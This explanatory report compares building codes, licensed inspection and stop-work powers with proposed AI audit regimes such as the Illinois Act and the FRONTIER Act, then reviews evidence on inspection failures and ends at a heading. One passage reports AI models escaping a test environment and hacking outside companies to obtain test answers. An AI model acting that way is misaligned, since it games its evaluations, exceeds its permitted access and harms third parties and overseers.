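# Building codes and licensed inspection as a model for AI standards and audits

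## How do building codes and inspections work?

A building code is a set of legally binding rules for designing, constructing, altering and maintaining buildings. Its main purpose is to protect the health and safety of the people inside. In many countries a ministry writes the code. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2023), private organisations write model codes, which have no legal force on their own, and states, cities, tribes and territories decide which to turn into law. The federal government mostly limits itself to setting the rules for its own buildings, military buildings and manufactured homes.

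### Who writes the rules, and who makes them law

American codes grew out of city fires and the losses they caused insurers. Fire destroyed much of central Chicago in 1871 and of Baltimore in 1904. In 1905 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, published a model code for cities to adopt. Over the following decades three associations of building officials each wrote a model code, and each code took hold in a different part of the country. An architect who worked across regions had to know all three. The Congressional Research Service traces today's arrangement to the merger of those associations into the International Code Council (ICC), founded in 1994 to produce a single national set of codes.

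The International Code Council (ICC) publishes fifteen codes. Its International Building Code covers apartment blocks, offices, schools and most other large buildings, while a separate residential code covers houses and townhouses of up to three storeys. Anyone may propose a change for free. A committee hears the proposal and recommends for or against it, the public comments, and the ICC's governmental members cast the final votes. These members are public safety officials with no financial interest in the outcome, according to the preface to the ICC's *2024 International Building Code* (2023).

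Industry has plenty of influence before that point. Trade associations nominate some of the committee members. The National Association of Home Builders reported in *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) that it got the outcome it wanted on 85% of the proposals affecting housing. That figure is the association's own count. Its losses include flood-resistant design, which the 2027 codes extend to the 500-year floodplain over its objection. A new "three strikes" rule helped the association by keeping proposals that fail at both committee hearings and again at the public comment hearing from reaching the final online vote. In the past, officials had used that vote to revive energy rules that the hearings had rejected.

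The International Code Council (ICC) has no power to enforce its codes, so they don't bind builders until a government adopts them. A state or city adopts a code by reference, in an ordinance that cites the title and edition and prints only the local changes. Anyone can read the codes free online, but the ICC keeps the copyright and sells the books, so the State of Oklahoma's *Adopted Building Codes* page offers only the state's amendments for download. Practice varies a good deal among states. According to the ICC's *Code Adoption Process by State* (2019), local governments in Arizona choose their own codes, while California adopts codes for the whole state and leaves local jurisdictions to enforce and amend them. The American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* shows that every state has adopted at least one ICC code in some fashion.

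The rules come in two forms. A prescriptive requirement states what to build. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a maximum spacing between the studs, the upright timbers in a wall, on the first floor of a two-storey house. A performance requirement states the result and leaves the method open, such as a limit on the compressive stress in a floor's lumber. Most codes rely mainly on prescriptive requirements because they are easier to check. An inspector can check stud spacing with a tape measure, but a stress limit takes a calculation and someone competent to review it. In *Building regulatory capacity-building essential ingredients*, its advice to governments, the International Code Council grants that performance-based codes leave more room for new solutions but warns that officials find them harder to enforce.

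### One apartment block, from permit to occupancy

For example, an owner who wants to build a six-storey apartment block with concrete foundations and a steel frame, in a city that has adopted a recent edition of the code, first hires a state-licensed architect or engineer. The permit application includes the drawings, a soil report and a "statement of special inspections", which lists the critical work that a specialist must check and whether the specialist must watch each item continuously or only visit from time to time. The International Code Council's *Special Inspection Manual* sets out these duties and most of those that follow.

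Plan review comes next. The building official, whom the city appoints to run its building department, checks the documents against the code or has the department's plan reviewers do it. Each jurisdiction decides what credentials its reviewers and inspectors need and may rely on outside bodies to test them. The Utah State Board of Education's guidance on school construction, for example, refers to a code official who holds both an ICC certification and a licence. If the plans don't meet the code, the official refuses the permit and construction cannot lawfully start.

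Once work begins, the department's inspectors come at fixed points, and what the next step will hide determines the order. The list in the Massachusetts State Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* is typical:

- the footings, when the trenches are open and the reinforcing steel is in place;
- the floor slab, before anyone pours concrete over the steel and conduits;
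- the frame, with the bracing and roof deck on but the pipes and wires still visible;
- the plasterboard, before anyone tapes the joints;
- the seals where pipes and cables pass through fire-resistant walls, before anything covers them;
- insulation, windows and heating equipment, for the energy rules;
- the whole building, when all the work under the permit is complete.

At each of these points, the code requires the contractor to get the building official's approval before working beyond the inspected stage. The contractor must correct any defective work and leave it uncovered until the official allows it to be covered. In its commentary on the 2021 edition, the International Code Council calls inspection "arguably the most critical aspect of building department operations".

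Some work, such as structural welds, deep foundations and sprayed fireproofing, is beyond a general inspector, so the owner pays a private special inspection agency to inspect it. The International Code Council's *2018 Special Inspection Study Companion* explains that the contractor may not hire the agency, and that the agency must show the building department that it is competent and independent of the contractor. But the Virginia Administrative Code lets the contractor hire the agency when the contractor is also the owner, as when a developer builds its own block.

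The building official approves each agency before it starts. Since 2013, New York City has also required accreditation for agencies in its top class, the only ones that may inspect major buildings, according to IAS's *Special Inspection Agency Accreditation* (2020). IAS, the International Accreditation Service, assesses an agency's equipment, procedures, staff qualifications and freedom from conflicts of interest. It is a subsidiary of the ICC, so the organisation that writes the code also vouches, through IAS, for some of the private firms that check buildings against it. The brochure, which is promotional, says assessors have found agencies without daily reports, welders whose certificates nobody had verified, welds in place of bolts, and fireproofing that nobody had inspected.

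A special inspector who finds a bad weld reports it, and the architect or engineer in charge approves a remedy. If the contractor doesn't carry it out, the building official can withhold approval for the next stage. Only the official, not the inspector, can issue a stop-work order, which immediately halts the work in question. The International Code Council tells officials to use it only as a last resort. An owner who thinks the official has misread the code can appeal to a board whose members know construction and do not work for the city. The board can correct the official's interpretation but cannot waive a requirement.

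At the end, the official reviews the final report on the special inspections, carries out the final inspection and issues the certificate of occupancy. Nobody may use the building without one. A refusal puts considerable pressure on the owner, who by this stage has spent nearly all the money and collected no rent. Under the South Prairie Municipal Code's *Section 111*, a Washington town's version of the rule, issuing the certificate does not approve a violation. Fire inspectors may keep coming back for as long as the building stands.

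Five terms from this process are easy to mix up. In an inspection, someone examines the work itself, such as the steel in a footing, against the code and the approved plans. In an audit, someone examines how an organisation does its work, as when the building official checks that a special inspection agency has qualified people on site. Certification is a body's formal statement that a product or person meets a standard; fire doors and welders are both certified. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to inspect, test or certify. Licensing is a government's permission to practise, which the government can take away. "Licensed inspector" is an umbrella term for any person or firm that a public authority has authorised to check work against a code, and whose authorisation it can withdraw, including the city's own inspectors and the approved private agencies.

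### How a new method gets into the code

A code that allowed only methods it had already approved would exclude anything invented after it was published. The ICC addresses this with a clause on alternative materials, designs and methods. SBCA's *Alternative materials*, a trade association page, reproduces the 2015 edition's clause, which requires the building official to approve an alternative if they find that it meets the intent of the code and is at least equivalent, for its purpose, to what the code prescribes. The Washington Administrative Code's version, *Section C102—Alternative materials, design and methods of construction and equipment*, lists some of the ways the alternative must be equivalent, including strength and fire resistance.

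If there is too little evidence for a new method, the official can require tests. Under the 2024 provisions described in *2024 IBC Update*, a presentation from WABO, Washington's association of building officials, if no recognised test exists, the official approves the procedure and someone acceptable to the official must run it. The official only has to decide whether the new method does at least as well as the one already in the code, not how safe a building ought to be.

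Tall timber buildings are one example. They use "mass timber", large structural panels and beams that manufacturers make by bonding smaller pieces of wood together. The 2015 edition of the code recognized one kind, cross-laminated timber, according to the International Code Council, but the height limits for wooden buildings stayed low. A developer who wanted to build higher had to persuade the local official. Before the code changed, at least 35 tall timber projects of 7 to 24 storeys were awaiting approval in 21 jurisdictions, Building Design+Construction reported. Each jurisdiction's building department faced much the same question about fire.

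In late 2015 the American Wood Council, a timber industry body, asked the ICC's board to set up a committee on the subject. Bland (2019) gives the industry's account of what followed in *Groundbreaking*. A fire protection engineer from Clark County, Nevada, led the committee, which included code and fire officials. The committee decided it needed fire tests. Testers built a two-storey timber structure with a furnished one-bedroom apartment on each level and set five fires in it.

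In the first test, two layers of plasterboard covered all the timber, and after three hours the wood behind them had not charred significantly. In the second, about 30% of the ceiling in the living room and bedroom was bare. Once the furniture had burned up, the fire on the exposed timber mostly went out on its own, because a layer of char protected the wood underneath. In the third, the same happened with bare walls. The last two tests were of sprinklers. In one, the testers let the fire grow for 23 minutes before turning on the water, and the sprinklers still brought it under control quickly.

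The committee put forward 14 proposals in the 2018 round. The governmental members approved all of them, and the ICC announced the result in February 2019. The proposals added three new types of construction to the 2021 edition. The tallest may reach 18 storeys, with noncombustible material over all the timber. The second may reach 12, with some timber exposed, and the third may reach 9. Koch, Hunter and Amini say the whole effort took nearly five years. The edition also added an inspection for joints that a wooden cover protects from fire. An inspector now has to see the cover before any other finish goes over it.

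The rules kept changing after that. In 2021, designers of the 12-storey type could leave up to 20% of the ceiling or 40% of the walls bare, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *How Tall Mass Timber Touches the Sky and Matches the Fire Performance*. The 2024 edition allowed fully bare ceilings, and a proposal to reverse this change failed in the 2027 round, as the Softwood Lumber Board's *2027 I-Code Wins Keep Wood Products Competitive* reports. The industry that stood to gain started this process and still lobbies over it, but it had to pass the fire tests and win a vote of public officials before the code changed.

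### New editions and old buildings

The International Code Council (ICC) revises its codes every three years. The 2024 edition went to print in August 2023. For the 2027 edition, the ICC moved to one continuous three-year cycle to vet proposals in more depth (ICC, 2023). Final voting had finished by August 2026, and the home builders expected the building code to be published that September and the residential code in February 2027.

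A new edition does not affect construction until a government adopts it, which usually takes years. Maryland law gives the state 18 months from publication to adopt an edition and local governments another 12 to amend it and begin enforcement, according to the International Code Council's *Code Adoption for FEMAs BRIC Program FY20*. Many places are slower. The International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2025), a chart from July 2025, lists Wyoming on the 2024 edition of the building code, Utah, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin on the 2021 edition, West Virginia on 2018 and Texas on 2012. Being one edition behind seems common, and some states are several behind. Where an edition older than 2021 applies unamended, the developer of an 18-storey timber tower still has to persuade the local official to approve it. The lag may also be growing. In July 2026, Building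 Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026) named affordability as the main reason for the move to longer cycles.

Existing buildings are mostly exempt from new code requirements. An owner can generally keep using a building that met the code when it was built, but newer requirements apply when the owner repairs, alters, extends or moves it, or changes its use. The International Code Council's *2024 International Existing Building Code* covers these cases. The Council's *2021 International Building Code* still applies a separate property maintenance code to existing premises, including their fire and life safety hazards. But if the six-storey block opens under the 2021 edition and nobody alters it, its owner may keep its original stairs and fire walls for decades, even if later editions set different requirements for new buildings.

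## Who proposes a similar system for AI, and what would it look like?

The idea of a building code for software is about ten years older than the current debate over AI audits. Its main advocate was Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher at George Washington University. In his May 2013 slides, *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes* (Landwehr, 2013), he asked what such a code could require of the software that runs critical infrastructure, and what an inspector could check. He suggested rules on programming languages, automated checks and security architecture, and preferred examining the finished software to examining how a company had made it. He also listed doubts that a group of researchers had raised the year before. They thought that software might change too fast for a code and that it was more complex than any building.

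Landwehr made the case more fully in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*. He compared security staff to firefighters in a medieval city whose builders keep putting up firetraps. One of his examples was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that went unnoticed for more than two years. The programmers had made an elementary mistake by not properly checking the bounds of a memory buffer.

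Earlier government efforts to improve commercial software security had little effect on most of the industry. Landwehr gave two reasons why a building code might do better. First, practitioners write building codes before governments adopt them, so software experts could agree on a code, perhaps with insurers' support, without waiting for a contentious new law. Second, building inspections are fairly simple, and similar checks were becoming practical for software because attackers mostly exploit programming mistakes that automated tools can find.

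He attached the condition that the code exclude any requirement that only intensive expert review could check, because there would never be enough qualified reviewers. The AI proposals of 2026 depend heavily on that kind of review.

Two workshops tried to write such a code. The first met in New Orleans in November 2014, with forty people from device makers, standards bodies, government and universities. Landwehr (2015) published their draft model code for the security of medical device software in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda For Medical Device*. It covers how the software is written (the "bricks") but not its architecture. One element, for instance, calls for a programming language that makes memory errors impossible or, failing that, a safer part of another language or automatic protections. Each element also states what an outside evaluator would need in order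 to check it. The draft leaves open who would judge compliance and what to do about older devices, and the group had no plans to maintain it.

Landwehr and Valdes (2017), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda for Power System*, reported a similar draft for the electricity industry. Besides setting requirements for the software itself, its participants asked vendors to follow a secure development process and keep evidence of it. That is harder to check, since most products contain software that other people wrote. The draft therefore requires a "bill of materials" listing where the software came from. Landwehr and Valdes wrote that the code would need a permanent body that could revise it. Landwehr's drafts had no equivalent of the International Code Council, which revises building codes, or of the thousands of local governments that enforce them.

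### Building inspectors in the case for AI audits

Recent advocates of AI audits mostly mention building codes in passing. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, does so in *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*. The essay cites the Chicago fire of 1871 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 workers in New York. Forum AI argues that builders largely vouched for their own work before such disasters, whereas independent inspectors now check that buildings are habitable. It concludes that AI models also need independent certification, which private bodies should provide using transparent standards written by experts.

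The last step doesn't follow from the building example. A building official can stop the work, no matter who employs the special inspectors. Forum AI cites LEED, a label for environmentally friendly buildings, as an example of private certification, but an owner can open a building without it. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it focuses on political bias, which is very different from fire safety.

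In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) list inspectors, auditors, standards bodies and insurers among the outside institutions that grow up around every transformative technology, though they do not mention building codes. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The public learned about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield use the comparison with other industries to argue that someone independent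 should check AI companies, but they say little about what rules that person would apply.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield had been working on that question for some years. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two shortages. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have the knowledge, but voters have no hold over them, and many of the choices are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for a useful product. (Both authors had ties to developers at the time, Hadfield to OpenAI and Jack Clark to Anthropic.)

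Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete. Regulators may write ordinary rules and punish violations, or build new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a ministry would, though they accept that the approach won't suit every case.

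A regulatory market is less like building regulation than it first appears. An American city adopts one building code, which every inspector applies to every builder. In a regulatory market, the government writes only a performance requirement, and each private regulator devises its own way of meeting it. A city that regulated buildings this way would require a low rate of deaths from fire and collapse, then license several competing firms to write codes and inspect against them.

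Fathom developed the idea into the independent verification organization, or IVO. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed expert bodies verify whether AI systems meet them. Companies choose whether to take part, and those that do get more legal certainty and a signal that customers can trust. Builders, by contrast, must get a permit, and the federal bill that Fathom now supports would make verification mandatory for the largest AI developers.

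### The Illinois Act

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting, but those laws did not require outside audits.

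The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A year later, these developers must publish and follow their own frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines those as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

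The audits also start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough, if that is later. Once a year, an outside auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor explains any significant departures, recommends improvements and examines the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

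The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody licenses the auditor, though the Act requires "demonstrated competence" and audits that follow generally accepted standards, which it doesn't name.

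This is a compliance audit, and it works like checking a building against its owner's plans. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests and respected the threshold, but the company can pass even if the threshold was far too high. A city, by contrast, compares the owner's plans with the building code before construction starts. The Illinois Act lists topics that a framework must address and leaves the content to the developer.

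### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill is meant to fill that gap for the biggest companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Republican senators blocking attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation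 Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reported on November 27 that Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline, so the details below, which come from the July text, may change.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of frontier models by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

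Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, under a requirement worded much as in Illinois and with the same rules on fees and financial interests. Unlike in Illinois, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO for an adequacy assessment, a judgement of whether their safety measures are good enough. The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO concludes that a new capability makes an earlier favourable finding untrue, it must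 report this within seven days. The assessments cover both released models and those the developer uses only internally.

To meet the bill's standard, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. This performance requirement is much looser than a limit on the stress in a floor's timber, because the bill sets no number and specifies no test. Each organisation that applies for an IVO licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Whether anyone can measure AI risks well enough to do this is a separate problem.

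To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would have to disclose its sources of funding and regularly check its own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The developer still chooses which licensed IVO to hire, an arrangement that critics of private inspection dispute. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on any of these grounds:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
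- the IVO departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models that it verified fail the safety standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not carry out;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has not met its other obligations under the bill.

The bill relies heavily on the threat of losing the licence to discipline IVOs, because it protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. They can still be sued for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

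An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the IVO, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. This division of roles resembles building inspection, where the special inspector reports and the official stops the work.

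In the United States, states and cities choose their own building codes. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement, although lawyers could argue over whether an existing law is "new".

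### The parts side by side

| Building regulation | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| **Code:** detailed, mostly prescriptive requirements | No technical code; a list of topics for the developer's framework | No technical code; minimum requirements for frameworks, still to be written, and a general test of benefits against risks |
| **Adoption:** a state or city turns a model code into law | The developer writes its own framework and must follow it | The same, within the federal minimum requirements |
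| **Inspector:** city staff and approved private agencies examine the work | An outside auditor checks compliance every year | The same, plus an IVO for very large developers at least every six months |
| **Licence:** a public authority authorises inspectors and can withdraw its approval | None for auditors | None for auditors; the Commerce Department licenses IVOs |
| **Stop-work power:** the building official | No counterpart; the attorney general can sue for penalties | The Secretary of Commerce, if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
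| **Certificate of occupancy:** nobody may use the building without one | None; the developer publishes a report at or before release | None; the same kind of report, and a large developer must also register |

The last row matters most in practice. An apartment block stays empty until the building official approves it, and the official can hold up the project over one bad footing. But an AI developer under either text can release a model as soon as it has published its report. To keep a model off the market, the federal government would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent and defend that finding at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

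### Licensed engineers and tested aircraft

A licence for AI engineers, like the one architects need, would cover the people who build the models. Landwehr and Valdes come close to this idea when they discuss reasons to trust a piece of software. One possible reason is confidence in its makers, which they note could lead to certifying individuals and recording which software those people produced. They don't develop the idea, and they think examining the software itself gives the strongest assurance.

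There are good reasons why licensing has not gone further. *We Need a Building Code For Building Code* cites a National Academies study which found that cybersecurity lacked the stable knowledge and skills that define a profession. It adds that the software industry has fought off licensing nearly everywhere, except in areas like flight control and nuclear plants. With AI, licensing is also harder because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, people write the training procedure but the machine produces the model that the company releases. A licence could show that an engineer knows how to train a model, but not that the engineer knows what the model will do. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act licenses a developer's engineers, and the lead auditor is the person who has to sign for the audit.

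The other template is aviation, under which a government agency would test or approve each AI model before release. Aviation fits AI better than buildings do in one respect, because a single airliner design, like a single AI model, serves many customers, and one approval could cover them all. Freedman and Hadfield briefly make the comparison, pointing out that if Boeing found a structural fault during testing, it would not be the only one deciding whether the plane could fly. But they use it to support licensed private verifiers and do not propose a federal testing agency.

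Forum AI also cites Boeing as a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety oversight to the company, whose employees acted as the agency's representatives. Two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had withheld critical information about the plane's new flight control software. A government tester of AI would be similarly tempted to delegate, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

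## Do codes and inspections make buildings safer, and why does inspection fail?

Some of the best evidence that building codes reduce damage comes from Florida. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes there, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The disaster prompted the state to replace a patchwork of local codes with one strict code. Several hurricanes then hit houses built before and after the change, so the damage to the two groups can be compared.

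Florida already had building codes when Hurricane Andrew hit in 1992. In its history of the statewide code, the International Code Council (ICC) blames the damage on inconsistent codes and lenient enforcement, and attributes $4 billion of the insured losses to poor enforcement in Miami-Dade County alone. The ICC sells codes, so it has a financial interest in this explanation.

### Florida's losses before and after the new code

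Florida's statewide building code took effect in 2002. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, studied residential insurance policies and claims across the state from 2001 to 2010 and found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. *Building for Disaster*, their account for general readers in Brink News, explains that the 72% combines two effects. Homes that met the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones, and their owners were less likely to file a claim. If the two effects simply multiply, owners of the newer homes filed about 40% fewer claims.

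The researchers then found that each extra dollar spent on construction saved $6 in losses, and that the code paid for itself in about eight years. In an earlier working paper of the same title, the figures were $5 and ten years. The ratio evidently depends on the assumptions, but the savings were well above the extra cost in both versions.

None of the seven hurricanes that struck Florida in 2004 and 2005 was comparable in strength to Andrew, according to Verisk's *Florida's investment in building codes pays off*. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the new houses would fare in another Andrew. It also covers insured property but not deaths or injuries.

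The bigger problem for judging inspection is that the 72% covers both the rules and their enforcement. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, note that losses depend on both, and that how well local officials enforce even a strong state code is normally an open question. Florida provides good evidence for strict rules backed by inspection. The evidence that inspection itself made the difference is much weaker, and a large part of it is the $4 billion estimate from Andrew.

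### What codes cost, and who shapes them

The most common estimates of what codes cost come from builders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 2022 survey in which members of two housing trade associations attributed 11% of the cost of new apartments to code changes since 2012. In *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?*, Potter (2026) says codes are almost certainly the biggest regulatory influence on construction costs. His most thorough figures come from the home builders' association, though he warns that they are probably somewhat biased. For each new edition of the residential code, the association prices every change on several reference houses of the same size in different regions. Some changes in the 2015 edition, such as bigger footings in certain cases, added a few hundred dollars, and others saved money.

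Most such studies compare one edition of a code with an earlier one, so they do not show what a house would cost with no code. Potter doubts that builders could do as they liked without a code. Insurers and mortgage lenders already impose their own requirements and would rely on them more, and architects and engineers would still have legal duties.

Cato's criticism of how the rules are chosen is stronger. The ICC asks anyone proposing a change to estimate its effect on construction costs, but not to put a monetary value on its benefits, and proposers rarely do. One recent proposal would require lifts to have audio-visual communication for trapped passengers who cannot hear. Its proposers claimed no added cost in the version for the main building code, but up to $5,000 per new lift in the version for existing buildings. Few of the officials who vote on proposals have time to check such estimates.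 In the 2019 cycle, nearly 2,300 officials cast close to 370,000 votes, or about 160 each.

Manufacturers gain from rules that require their products, while the builders' lobby mostly pushes for looser codes. Industry influence can therefore make a code stricter or looser, depending on which groups take part. Since 2009 the model residential code has required sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses. Only California and Maryland have adopted this requirement statewide, partly because trade associations opposed it, and 29 states forbid local governments from imposing it. The builders may have been right to object, since a Massachusetts study that Cato cites found that the requirement failed a cost-benefit test.

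Cato would replace the officials' mass vote with a smaller group of representative stakeholders and hire economists to analyse proposals. Hiring economists seems a clear improvement. The smaller group might give industry more say, because currently only public officials can vote at the final stage.

Cato argues that an expensive safety rule can also reduce safety if it stops new homes from being built, because more people then stay in older homes, which are generally less safe. Cato credits sensible codes with part of the long decline in city fires but thinks rising living standards may have mattered more.

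### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. A refurbishment completed the year before had wrapped the concrete building in combustible cladding and insulation. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* summarises the causes it identified as decades of government failure, a slapdash construction culture and dishonest manufacturers. England had regulations, fire tests, product certificates and inspectors, but none of them stopped the combustible materials from being installed.

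The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, made by Arconic, had a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. Arconic's tests showed that the cassettes performed far worse in a fire than the riveted panels, and the inquiry found that from 2005 the company deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were.

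Celotex made most of the insulation. Its product failed a full-scale wall test in early 2014. For a second test that May, the company put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. The test report left out the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as acceptable for tall buildings. A third manufacturer, Kingspan, used a 2005 test of one wall to sell its insulation for tall buildings in general, although the results of such a test apply only to the design tested.

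The bodies that should have caught this depended on the manufacturers for business. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, ran the Celotex tests. According to the inquiry, some of its senior staff advised manufacturers on how best to meet the test criteria. The British Board of Agrément, whose certificates designers relied on, certified Arconic's panels without seeing the poor cassette test results, which Arconic had withheld. The inquiry concluded that the board had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously.

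The last check was building control, the English term for plan review and inspection. At Grenfell, the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, was responsible for it. The inquiry found that the council's department failed to ensure the design complied with the regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. The surveyor in charge had too many projects and was not trained well enough for this one, and the council still issued a completion certificate.

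Private payment therefore can't fully explain why inspections fail. A public inspector may be overworked, or may trust a certificate that nobody should have issued. But the council also faced some commercial pressure, because English builders could choose between it and private "approved inspectors". The inquiry found that competing for this work gave councils a conflict of interest similar to that of the private firms. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest in the process should perform building control.

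### Taking the choice of inspector away from the builder

Turkey went further than England in handing inspection to private firms, but later stopped letting owners choose the firm. Its 2001 building inspection law began in 19 pilot provinces and reached the whole country in 2011 (Sahin and Elghazouli, 2023). Private firms licensed by the government checked the plans and the work, and the building's owner could hire any of them. According to EMO, the Turkish chamber of electrical engineers, the owner often gave the contractor a power of attorney to sign the inspection contract, which let the builder choose its own inspector.

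Since 1 January 2019 the environment ministry has assigned the inspection firm electronically. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each city has a list of firms for each of three groups of buildings, and a draw before a notary sets the initial order. Each firm's score starts at zero and rises by the price of every contract it takes on. The next job goes to the firm with the lowest score. Neither side can end a contract without grounds that the ministry accepts. Mondaq's *Significant amendments made to building inspection legislation* describes how a formula sets the fee from floor area and official unit costs. A builder can no longer choose a lenient firm or promise it more work.

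Nobody seems to have measured whether this made buildings safer. In *Yapı Denetim Firmaları İçin Uygulanan Havuz Sisteminin Osmaniye İli Özelinde Değerlendirilmesi*, Boysal, Güvel and Budak (2026) surveyed people involved in construction in one southern province, Osmaniye, and compared how work was distributed among inspection firms before and after the 2019 change. The distribution became fairer. Respondents also thought the 2019 reform had done more for construction quality than the 2011 one, but the study did not test any buildings.

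The old problems appear to have survived. Temizel and Aladağ (2025), in *Root-cause analysis of building inspection firm-based problems*, report that the authorities had audited inspection firms 154,682 times, fined them 85.5 million lira and imposed 3,165 temporary bans on taking projects, yet irregularities persisted. They also reviewed 28 Turkish studies. Seventeen described poor quality control because firms had too few staff, which assigning firms to projects does not fix, and 15 described people listed as employees only to sign documents. Some of this research predates the reform, and most of it consists of opinion surveys, so it can't show whether things got better or worse after 2019.

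The earthquakes of February 2023 were a poor test of the reform. About 97% of the buildings that collapsed in Kahramanmaraş, one of the worst-hit provinces, predated a major 1997 update of the seismic code, according to a study cited by Temblor, so most were also older than the inspection law. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Inspections of some collapsed buildings made ‘on paper’*, experts said that firms inspecting newer buildings had rented engineers' diplomas and carried out inspections without visiting the site. Human Rights Watch's *Lack of Justice* (2024) accuses municipal officials of issuing permits for flawed projects and then signing off on unsafe buildings.

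### A randomised trial in Gujarat

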